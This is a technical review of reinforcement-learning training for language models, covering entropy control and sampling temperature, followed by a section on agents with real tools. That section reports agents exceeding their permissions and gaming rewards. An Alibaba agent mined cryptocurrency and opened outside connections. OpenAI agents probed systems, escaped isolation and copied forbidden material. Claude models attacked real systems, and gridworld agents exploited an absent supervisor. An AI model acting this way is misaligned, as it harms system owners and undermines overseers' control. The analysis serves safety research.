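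Verma concludes that no fixed bonus can work, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. A coefficient that is right at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. This is a good explanation of why the bonus is hard to set, but the conclusion is too strong, since Cui and colleagues found a coefficient that kept entropy stable. Verma also gives conflicting summaries of the third run. In one, entropy collapsed again, and in the other, it still exploded, but more slowly.

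The evidence for the fifth run is weaker than its entropy curve suggests. At step 750 the agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but the test used only about 36 questions, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. On 500 questions it scored 55.6% in one evaluation and 44.0% in a later one. The fifth run also combined Clip-Cov with a more elaborate reward, so Clip-Cov may not account for all of the improvement. One person ran these small-scale experiments with a single model, and they are most useful as a detailed account of how such runs fail.

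### Letting feedback set the bonus

If no fixed entropy coefficient suits the whole of training, an algorithm can adjust the coefficient as training proceeds, as soft actor-critic does. Zhang and colleagues set the target at 40% of the model's initial entropy, so a model that starts at 0.37 nats has a target of about 0.15 nats. Their method changes the coefficient by the same amount after each step, however far entropy is from the target.

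They also give harder questions a larger bonus. If g is the share of right responses to a question, its coefficient is

α · max(0, 0.2 − g) / 0.2

A question with no correct responses out of eight gets the full α, one with a single correct response gets 0.375α, and one with two or more gets no bonus. This avoids encouraging randomness on questions the model already does well on.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 46.0% with GRPO to 55.4% with the full method. On the 2024 AIME problems, GRPO scored 20.5%, a fixed and carefully tuned bonus 23.4%, the adaptive coefficient 29.4%, and the full method 31.4%, so most of the improvement there came from adapting the coefficient. However, the full method was only slightly better than Clip-Cov, an existing remedy that averaged 55.0% on the four sets.

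Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, controls entropy without the bonus by choosing which responses to train on. They found that right responses lower entropy and wrong ones raise it. When entropy falls below a chosen range, Entrocraft therefore discards responses with positive advantages, and when entropy rises above the range, it discards those with negative advantages. For example, if two of eight responses are right and entropy is too low, the update uses only the six wrong ones.

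This moves entropy to its target within a few steps, so a user can set an entropy curve for the whole of training. Li and colleagues report that a four-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed an ordinary eight-billion-parameter one, and that it kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off. The chance of solving a 2025 AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts was 50% higher than with the baseline. The drawback is that training sometimes has to ignore the model's correct answers, which could hinder learning on hard questions where such answers are rare.

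### When more entropy does not help

Jin and colleagues found much smaller benefits from controlling entropy. With four updates per batch of responses, ordinary GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.018 nats and scored 45.0% on their mathematics tests. A simpler adaptive bonus kept entropy at 0.31 nats and scored 45.4%. Clip-Cov scored 45.0% and KL-Cov 43.5%. These results do not directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because Jin and colleagues used a different model, already specialised in mathematics, and limited responses to 4,096 tokens. They do suggest that a method's nine-point gain in one setting may almost disappear in another.

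Their experiments also suggest causes of collapse unrelated to the bonus. GRPO often splits a batch of responses into parts and updates the model after each part, so the later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on the training questions but by less than one on the mathematics tests, which suggests that the model was memorising its training data. Making fewer updates per batch could therefore be worth trying before adding a new term to the objective.

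Low entropy did not always mean low scores. A model trained on 616 similar questions finished training with an entropy of 0.024 nats, yet scored 45.1% on the mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for a model trained on about 17,000. On programming problems, which were not in the training data, lower entropy was associated with higher scores.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that total entropy did not predict which method would do best. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early but still scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a seven-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov did well with a smaller model, but with this one its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then nearly every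 response was wrong, so there were few differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had no way to restore the model's performance.

The best entropy level is probably intermediate. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance improved as entropy moved away from collapse, then declined at higher levels. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with a target of 40% of initial entropy, and slightly worse results with targets on either side. Other projects can't simply copy a number from either result, because initial entropy varies with the model, the questions and the sampling temperature.

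### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve sometimes, which is often called sharpening. Cui and colleagues discuss a 2025 argument by Yang Yue and colleagues that training brings out abilities the base model already has and cannot take the model beyond them.

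The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If training makes it always solve the first problem but never the second, its accuracy rises to 50% and its pass@32 falls to 50%.

The table shows average pass@k in two of the studies, with k at 32 for Zhang and colleagues and 64 for Jin and colleagues.

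| Study and test | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 61.5% | 64.0% | 72.5% (adaptive bonus) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 76.0% (adaptive bonus) |
| Jin and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 68.4% | 71.3% | 75.8% (Clip-Cov) |
| Jin and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, programming and following instructions | 55.3% | 52.5% | 51.8% (Clip-Cov) |

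Zhang and colleagues' larger model fits the sharpening account well under ordinary GRPO, since its single-attempt accuracy rose from 33.1% to 46.0% while pass@32 hardly changed. With an adaptive bonus, pass@32 rose nearly ten points above the base model's, which supports Cui and colleagues' view that the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy and is not built into reinforcement learning. This breadth may not extend beyond the training subject. In the last row, models trained only on mathematics solved fewer problems on other tasks in 64 attempts than before that training.

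Even a clear rise in pass@k can't settle the dispute. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model once in five. Pass@32 then rises from 3% to 99.9%. In one sense nothing is new, because the base model could already produce the solution, but within 32 attempts the trained model almost always solves a problem that the base model usually fails. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that gives more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one through faulty reasoning.

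Verma sides with the sharpening account, partly because of a second series of experiments in which a 14-billion-parameter model tried to fix bugs in real software. Without any control, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens. A later run with several changes, including Clip-Cov and a KL penalty, stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model learned nothing. Verma thinks the bugs were too hard for a model of that size, so it had almost no successes to reinforce.

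## Setting the sampling temperature for language models, 2025 to 2026

The sampling temperature changes the answers a model generates during training, whereas an entropy bonus or a clipping rule changes what the model learns from those answers. The temperature is a single number that anyone can set before a run, but recommended values for training range from 0.7 to 1.5, and researchers disagree about whether it should rise or fall as training goes on.

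### A group of eight answers

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied and can produce more of these groups, but it also adds errors that build up over a long answer.

Suppose a question requires choosing a method and then getting 1,000 routine steps right. At a temperature of 1, the model gets each routine step wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, and it picks the right method 1% of the time on a hard question and 99% of the time on an easy one. If every choice is between two options, a temperature of τ raises the odds to the power of 1/τ. The table shows how often an answer is right, and how often a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones.

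| Temperature τ | Hard question: right answers | Hard question: mixed groups | Easy question: right answers | Easy question: mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.9% | 7% | 90% | 59% |
| 1.2 | 1.3% | 10% | 62% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 4% | 11% | 61% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model learns almost nothing from either question. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 helps on the hard question because the model tries the working method twice as often, even though 37% of its answers contain a slip. At 1.5, 88% of answers contain a slip. If there were 10,000 routine steps instead of 1,000, 1% of answers at 1.2 would be free of slips, and 1.0 would be the best of the four temperatures for the hard question.

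A group with both right and wrong answers is not always useful for training. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so a rare success on the hard question has a large effect. On the easy question at temperature 1.2, nearly every group is mixed, but 94% of the wrong answers use the right method and contain a slip in carrying it out. Training on them mostly teaches the model to avoid slips caused by the temperature.

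Choosing better questions also produces groups that mix right and wrong answers, without adding errors. For *POLARIS*, a training recipe for reasoning models, An, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model answer 40,000 mathematics questions eight times each. Removing the 14,000 questions the model always got right improved training. Removing every question it got right more than half the time went too far, because the remaining 19,000 were too hard.

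### Sampling at one temperature and updating at another

The training update depends on how likely the policy was to produce each token. If the program samples answers at one temperature and computes their probabilities at another, the update is biased.

Suppose the policy gives a probability of 10% to a token with a reward of 1 and 90% to a token with a reward of 0. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 produces the good token 13.8% of the time. An update that computes probabilities at a temperature of 1 treats the samples as if they were drawn at that temperature, so it raises the good token's score by 0.119 instead of 0.090. For a good token with a probability of 1%, the increase is about twice what it should be. Lowering the learning rate can't cancel the error because it differs from token to token.

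One solution is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature in the update as well. This removes the bias, but the update then improves the policy as it behaves at that temperature, so a model trained at 1.4 learns to answer well at 1.4. This may be why the finished models of An and colleagues need, by their account, a higher temperature in use than Qwen3, the family the smaller one came from.

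The other solution is to keep the update at a temperature of 1 and weight each token by its probability under the policy divided by its probability when sampled. The good token in the example gets a weight of 0.72. These weights can be very large when the sampling temperature is low. A token with a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1 would have a weight of about 350 million if it were sampled at 0.1. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the weights, which reintroduces some bias.

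Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tested the effect of omitting the correction. They sampled tokens at different temperatures, then updated the model either at those temperatures or at one fixed temperature. Matching the temperatures gave better results and steadier training, especially early on, when the gradients were large. They tested only models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the correction adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

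### Fixed temperatures and rising ones

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters at a temperature of 1. They had found that at 0.6 the sampling policy's entropy was low from the start on mathematics and soon became low on programming. The higher temperature gave lower test accuracy early in training but a larger improvement by the end, so anyone choosing between the two after a short trial would have picked 0.6.

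In contrast, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* got its best result at 0.85. An and colleagues attribute such differences to the starting model. They measured how accuracy and variety (the share of distinct four-word sequences) changed with temperature before training. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME problems was stable between 0.6 and 1.4, dropped slightly between 1.4 and 1.55, and collapsed above that.

One recommendation is to start training at the temperature where accuracy begins to fall, because the answers there are more varied and still mostly coherent. That temperature was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Qwen3-4B trained worse at the common settings of 0.6 and 1.0 than at 1.4.

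The same temperature produces less variety later in training, because the policy's probabilities have become more concentrated. After 800 steps, the stable range had moved to higher temperatures. An and colleagues therefore tested several temperatures after each stage and picked one that restored the earlier variety. They trained their smaller model at 1.4, 1.45 and 1.5 in successive stages, and the larger one at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1. This worked better than keeping the temperature constant.

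A rising temperature may only offset the sharpening of the policy, rather than make sampling more random. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, make this kind of correction by continuously adjusting the temperature to hold entropy steady.

Raising the temperature on a fixed timetable is riskier, because it rises whether or not the policy has sharpened. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, increased it from 0.9 to 1.5 over 200 training steps. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 42.8%, slightly higher than with the best fixed temperature. But the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts was 59.7%, lower than with any of the three fixed temperatures they tried.

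Zhuang and colleagues compared schedules that raise the temperature at the same overall rate. Raising it by 0.1 every 50 steps did about as well as raising it continuously, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps reduced accuracy. They suggest that each smaller increase came before the model had made use of the last one. That explanation is hard to accept, because a continuous rise gives the model no time to settle at all. The drop in accuracy may be noise.

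Whether entropy should go up or down may also depend on how much the model's right answers differ from its wrong ones. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* (2026) argues that this difference governs the effect of entropy and explains why studies disagree, and it proposes a schedule that follows the difference.

### Cooling within a single answer

AlphaGo Zero varied its moves only at the start of each game. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, apply a similar idea to text. Early tokens often settle the approach, while later ones fill in details, where randomness mostly causes mistakes. The temperature for token number t is

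τ_t = max(1 + τ_max − e^(t/d), τ_min)

where τ_max is the starting temperature, τ_min is the lowest one allowed, and d sets how slowly the answer cools. With their usual starting temperature of 1.2, the temperature falls to 1 after 0.18d tokens and to 0.1 after 0.74d.

They increase d by 5 at every training step, from an initial 25, because answers get longer during training. At the start of training, the formula reaches a temperature of 0.1 after only 19 tokens, so the rest of the answer is almost deterministic. At step 100 it reaches 1 after 96 tokens and 0.1 after 390. At step 1,000 it reaches the same temperatures after about 920 and 3,730 tokens. Classic exploration schedules do the reverse and make the first attempts the most random. For a seven-billion-parameter model they set the minimum temperature at 0.8, because lower values could produce plausible but wrong solutions.

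To test the underlying idea, they made a model branch into alternative continuations at different points in its answers. Majority votes were more accurate when the model branched early than when it branched late. They also argue from information theory that uncertainty tends to fall with each token. This is often true, but a model that always opens with the same phrase and then chooses a method is more uncertain at the choice than at the first word. Their schedule partly allows for this by keeping the temperature at 1 for the first few tokens, where models tend to repeat the question or use a stock phrase.

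In models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the method was more likely than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 to produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. It also improved the score of the worst of the 16 attempts, but this gain lasted only with truncated importance sampling, because the method sampled most tokens at a temperature other than 1.

### Different temperatures for different tokens

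A program can look for the important choices instead of assuming that they come early. Zhuang and colleagues compare each token's entropy with that of recent tokens, then sample at a high temperature where entropy is relatively high and at a lower one elsewhere. On the 2024 AIME problems, this method's average accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 18.0% at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and 17.5% at 1.2.

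The model also became less likely to solve a 2025 AIME problem at least once in 256 attempts. Its chance was 40.5%, compared with 44.4% before any training and 53.3% after training at a fixed temperature of 1.2. This narrowing is a poor result for a method meant to encourage exploration, and it would not have shown up in average accuracy.

They also tried sampling each question's answers at several temperatures, as a hedge against choosing a bad one. A mixture of 1.0 with four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 did as well as the best single temperature. When the four higher temperatures were between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. The answers sampled at 1.0 probably provided most of the useful successes, so sampling a few answers at a moderate temperature may be enough to prevent a bad choice from ruining a run.

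### Letting rewards choose the temperature

TAMPO, a method by Dang and colleagues, learns the temperature from answers already sampled. It uses one of ten temperatures, from 0.6 to 1.5, for each batch. It then calculates which temperature would have made each answer most likely, and raises the chance of using that temperature if the answer's advantage is positive or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

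For example, suppose an answer contains 100 choices between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. If the answer took the less likely token 15 times, it would have been most likely at a temperature of 1.27. If it took that token only five times, it would have been most likely at 0.75. TAMPO shifts towards higher temperatures when good answers take the less likely token more often than bad ones do, as in this example. It doesn't have to generate extra answers to do this, because it can recompute the probabilities from the same logits.

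In the main test, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method settled on a temperature near 1.3 after a short warm-up, then gradually lowered it. *POLARIS* instead raises the temperature during training, but this run lasted only 200 steps, so the policy may not have sharpened enough to need a higher temperature.

TAMPO's average accuracy on the five mathematics tests was 44.5%, compared with 42.6% for the best fixed temperature. However, the method replaces one number that needs tuning with at least two. When it always chose the temperature with the best record instead of sampling among the good ones, accuracy fell to 40.9%, below every fixed temperature in the comparison. With a slower rate of adjustment, accuracy was 41.6%.

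In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small added network to set the temperature for each token. The network takes the model's internal state as input and outputs whether to change the temperature and, if so, a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Training alternates between the language model and this network, using the same reward for both. The program stores every temperature used so that the update can recompute the probabilities correctly.

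They compared their method with several others on two Qwen3 models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and, for three of them, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Temperature during training | 1.7 billion parameters: accuracy | 1.7 billion: one in eight | 4 billion parameters: accuracy | 4 billion: one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
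| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Learned for each token | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

A fixed temperature of 1.2 gave higher average accuracy than TAMPO and nearly matched annealing. A well-chosen fixed temperature may therefore provide much of the benefit reported in the original papers on the two methods.

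The learned temperatures did better than all the other methods, but some of the gain may come from better sampling at test time instead of better learning, because each method kept its own temperature strategy during testing. The advantage shrank outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the four-billion-parameter model solved one more problem with learned temperatures than with the next best method.

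The network chose higher temperatures on words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations and in the final answer. On average, temperatures fell over the course of an answer, as they do under the annealing schedule, but individual answers had several peaks. The network also chose higher temperatures for harder problems. Over training, the average temperature rose, fell and then rose again, which a schedule that only raises or only lowers the temperature would not reproduce.

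With the larger model, choosing a new temperature at every token gave lower accuracy than choosing one for the entire answer. The method worked best when it could keep the temperature unchanged. It increased training time for the smaller model from 3 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 29 minutes.

### Comparing cold answers with hot ones

Unlike these methods, *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether extra randomness helped on a particular question. It samples one answer at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2. It calculates advantages across all four answers but updates the model only on the three sampled at 1.2.

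Suppose two of the three hot answers are correct. If the cold answer is wrong, each correct hot answer gets an advantage of 1. If the cold answer is correct, the advantage falls to 0.58, because the model could already solve the problem without the added randomness. If all three hot answers are correct and the cold one is wrong, the hot answers still get 0.58, although a group of just those three would have given no signal. A single cold answer is a noisy baseline for any one question, but the noise averages out over many questions.

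The method then gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities change most between the two temperatures. The table shows how each step affects average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at 0.3 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO at 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Cold and hot answers together | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| The same, with token weights | 69.4% | 70.2% |

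Changing the fixed temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 made little difference, and how the update used the answers mattered more. On the 14-billion-parameter model, TAMPO scored 68.0% and a small entropy bonus scored 67.8%, both close to the score of the version without token weights.

Lin and colleagues also found gains outside mathematics. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the best alternative. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 74.2% and 69.3%. The hot temperature did not need precise tuning, since values from 1.0 to 1.6 all gave competitive results, but 0.8 was too close to the cold temperature to be useful.

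### A procedure for choosing a temperature

A sensible procedure is to test the model before training it. Researchers can sample eight or more answers to each of a few hundred training questions at several temperatures, with the same length limit as in training, and record the accuracy, the variety of the answers and the share of mixed groups at each temperature. They can then remove questions that the model always gets right and start training at the temperature where accuracy begins to fall. The update should use the same temperature as the sampling or correct for the difference.

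If there is no time for this test, a fixed temperature between 1.0 and 1.2 is a reasonable default for mathematics with the Qwen models in these studies. There is much less evidence for other tasks. Most experiments used only mathematics for training and testing, often with models of four billion parameters or fewer. AIME scores are also coarse, since one problem changes a score by 3.3 points. He and colleagues also covered programming, and Lin and colleagues covered programming and simulated tasks. In all these settings, a program could check the result, and a bad attempt wasted only computing time.

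During the run, it is worth tracking entropy, the share of groups that are all right or all wrong, answer length, and accuracy on separate test questions at a fixed temperature. The chance of success in many attempts should be on the list too, because it can fall while average accuracy rises. These signs call for different changes:

| Sign | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Variety falls and test accuracy stops rising | The policy has sharpened | Repeat the temperature test and raise τ by 0.05 to 0.1, or more if entropy has fallen a lot |
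| More groups are all right | The questions have become too easy | Replace those questions before changing τ |
| Most groups are all wrong | The questions are too hard, or τ is causing slips | Test a lower τ, then add easier questions |
| Answers become incoherent | τ is too high | Lower τ |
| Answers grow until they hit the length limit | Either repetition or incoherence | Read some answers before changing τ |

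Lin and colleagues found that late in GRPO training, 16.0% of answers hit the length limit at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 12.4% at 1.2. A high share of answers hitting the limit therefore doesn't necessarily mean the temperature is too high, and lowering it could have increased that share.

None of these studies tested the procedure as a whole. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a temperature that looks best at first may later cause a collapse. In one of their runs, test accuracy dropped sharply after step 100 while the training reward looked normal. They fixed the problem by sampling half the tokens at the higher temperature and half at the lower one, instead of choosing by entropy. It therefore makes sense to save the model before each temperature change and to compare any adaptive method with a well-chosen fixed temperature over a full run.

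## Exploration by agents with real tools, 2025 to 2026

A language model can do damage when a program carries out what it writes. Developers connect models to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service, and call the combination an agent. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one.

When an agent has real tools, a single odd sample can delete a file, publish a private document or spend money. Suppose an agent issues 50 commands in each rollout and one command in a million does lasting damage. Someone using the agent at work would probably never notice a problem, but a training run with a million rollouts would include about 50 damaging commands. The reward may not reflect any of them. If the agent wipes someone's backups on the way to a correct answer, and the grading program checks only the answer, the rollout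 earns full reward.

### How a broken task can teach a bad habit

Suppose an office agent in training has to report how much the sales team spent on travel last month. It should look up the figure in the expense system, but the system is down throughout the task. The figure is also in a manager's private folder, which is unlocked but which the agent has no permission to use. The grading program checks only whether the number is correct.

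In seven of eight attempts, the agent reports that the system is down and receives a reward of 0. In the eighth, it opens the folder and receives a reward of 1. GRPO therefore makes the agent more likely to open the folder and less likely to admit that it could not do the task.

If the agent opens the folder in 1% of attempts, only 8% of groups contain such an attempt. The other groups have no effect, because all their rewards are zero. So whenever this task changes the policy, it makes the agent more likely to open the folder. These changes become more frequent as the agent opens the folder more often. Once it does so in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups contain at least one such attempt.

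The folder has no such effect when the expense system works. If seven attempts use the system and one uses the folder, all eight earn a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero. Training then neither encourages nor discourages opening the folder.

Lowering the temperature would only delay the habit. If the agent makes a single choice between two options, halving the temperature cuts its chance of opening the folder from 1% to about 0.01%, but its first success would bring the same reward. A neural network may also learn a broader habit than opening that folder, such as looking for another way in whenever a tool fails.

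### ROME

Researchers at Alibaba encountered unauthorised behaviour of this kind while training ROME, an open-source agent that writes software and operates a command line. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the first sign, a burst of firewall alerts about traffic from their training servers. The researchers initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the times of the alerts matched rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code.

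ROME tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its instructions did not include any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal risk.

The mining doesn't quite fit the folder example, because it didn't help the agent finish its tasks. The researchers call such behaviour a side effect of optimisation, but they give no figures for how often it happened or how well those rollouts scored. Training can reinforce a useless action if it occurs in a rollout that succeeds for other reasons, since the reward doesn't identify which steps mattered. That may have happened here, but the researchers don't establish that it did.

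### Probing in OpenAI's training runs

Better evidence of reinforcement comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, some of its models escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI also searched millions of earlier rollouts, including the models' written reasoning, for similar behaviour.

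In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed computer systems outside the bounds of their tasks, though OpenAI plotted the rise over only part of the run. Agents probed especially often when tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working.

One task required a post on a practice social media site to show a particular time, but the interface couldn't set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it had more control over the machine than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. Another agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. Both agents received a positive reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

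Misbehaviour was also linked to blocked tasks in the test that led to the break-in. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had suggested that some were impossible. Agents had improvised a message board to exchange information, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

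Persistence probably explains some of that difference. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget. An agent spends longer on a hard task, so it has more time to look for a way round it, even if a proper solution exists.

### Training pauses and the price of monitoring

OpenAI stopped work on the research model and its derivatives in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

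OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the company would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

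Anthropic had also paused training for several weeks in some higher-risk environments, the tasks and simulated surroundings in which its models learn (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. The company told Axios that it had used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

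OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents takes roughly 20% as much compute as generating their text and commands. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. For the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

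Monitoring overhead is a smaller share of a whole training run, because updating the model also takes computing. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work that attributes roughly 70% of the overhead of such training to rollouts. If rollouts also took 70% of the computing, full monitoring would add about 14% to the total.

### Was exploration to blame?

Temperature may have contributed to these incidents, but nothing in these accounts identifies it as the cause. If high temperature or an early random phase had caused them, the agents should have misbehaved most at the start of training and less as their policies became less random. In OpenAI's run, probing increased with training instead, and ROME's violations followed no clear pattern over time. Neither company compared different sampling temperatures.

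Random error is also a poor explanation because getting past a barrier could take a long sequence of sensible steps. If each of 20 necessary commands were an independent one-in-100 accident, the full sequence would occur once in 10^40 attempts. OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to finish their tasks, and they kept looking after the intended way had failed.

An agent may still need some randomness to try a forbidden route the first time, as in the folder example. Whether the behaviour then spreads depends on the reward. Anthropic tested this part of the explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 of its own environments in which cheating could earn reward. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other simulated systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public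 models misbehaved less.

This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce much more serious misbehaviour than the cheating itself. But Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their faults, and faulty environments make up a much smaller share of ordinary training. The experiment also didn't compare exploration settings, so it can't show how much those settings matter.

Faulty rewards don't explain every incident either. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Some of the models explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found examples of this biased reasoning in training, but it did not become more common as training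 went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's probing combines competent exploration, tasks with no working legitimate route, and rewards that did not depend on how the agent got its answer. The probing was unpenalised exploration, but it involved deliberate search more than random choice. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent that explores by following a plan could do more harm than one that acts at random. OpenAI's finding that misbehaviour increased with reasoning effort fits that warning.

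### Old gridworlds with language models

An agent that quickly finds a bad route may stop looking for a good one. Çağatan and Zhao studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), using text versions of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test grids from 2017. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four grids. In two of the grids, the agent learns from an observed reward while the researchers record a hidden one that reflects what they want.

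One of the two environments has a shortcut across a square that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. During training, the models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden reward of about 25. In the other environment, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track and should complete laps. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow instead. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, although completing laps could have brought the hidden reward to about 50. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards, with no such gap between them.

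An entropy bonus did not help. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same bad strategies as before, and with 0.1 they produced incoherent text and training became unstable. An untested value in between might have worked better. But the pattern resembles Verma's runs, in which a search agent lost its entropy without a bonus and became incoherent with a large one.

Çağatan and Zhao suggest that an entropy bonus adds the wrong kind of variety because it makes individual tokens less predictable, while finding a safer route requires the agent to commit to a different plan for many steps. Prompts that encouraged exploration worked at first, but the agent returned to the shortcut after finding it. Giving the agent a longer record of its past moves did not help, and neither did a training method that assigned credit to individual steps.

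They blame the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries the alternatives. That is plausible, but better exploration might not have solved the problem on these two grids. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more, so an agent that had tried every route would still have reason to take it. On the track, a much larger Qwen3 model completed laps without any extra training and earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for moving back and forth, so the trained models had little to gain by switching to laps.

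On the island grid, where the robot must reach a goal without falling into the water, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. Most of the trained models still learned to enter the water, mistaking it for the goal. Each step subtracts a point, so a rollout that ended quickly in the water scored better than one that wandered. One of the three runs with the largest model learned to reach the goal. The reward was correct and the agents needed to find a better route, so improved exploration could have helped.

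### Containing mistakes and repairing tasks

Developers usually train agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes should do no outside damage. They can fill it with imitations of real services. *Let It Flow* describes a practice shop with a real product catalogue, where agents could place orders, as well as imitation file systems and billing software. Each task runs in its own sandbox, so an agent that damages its files doesn't affect other tasks on the same machine.

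ROME acted outside its intended sandbox, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a supporting service that their sandboxes shared. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in stronger isolation, with separate network controls for the sandbox and for the computers around it. Two independent barriers that each stopped 99% of attempts would let only one attempt in 10,000 through, but the second would add little if both depended on the same faulty service.

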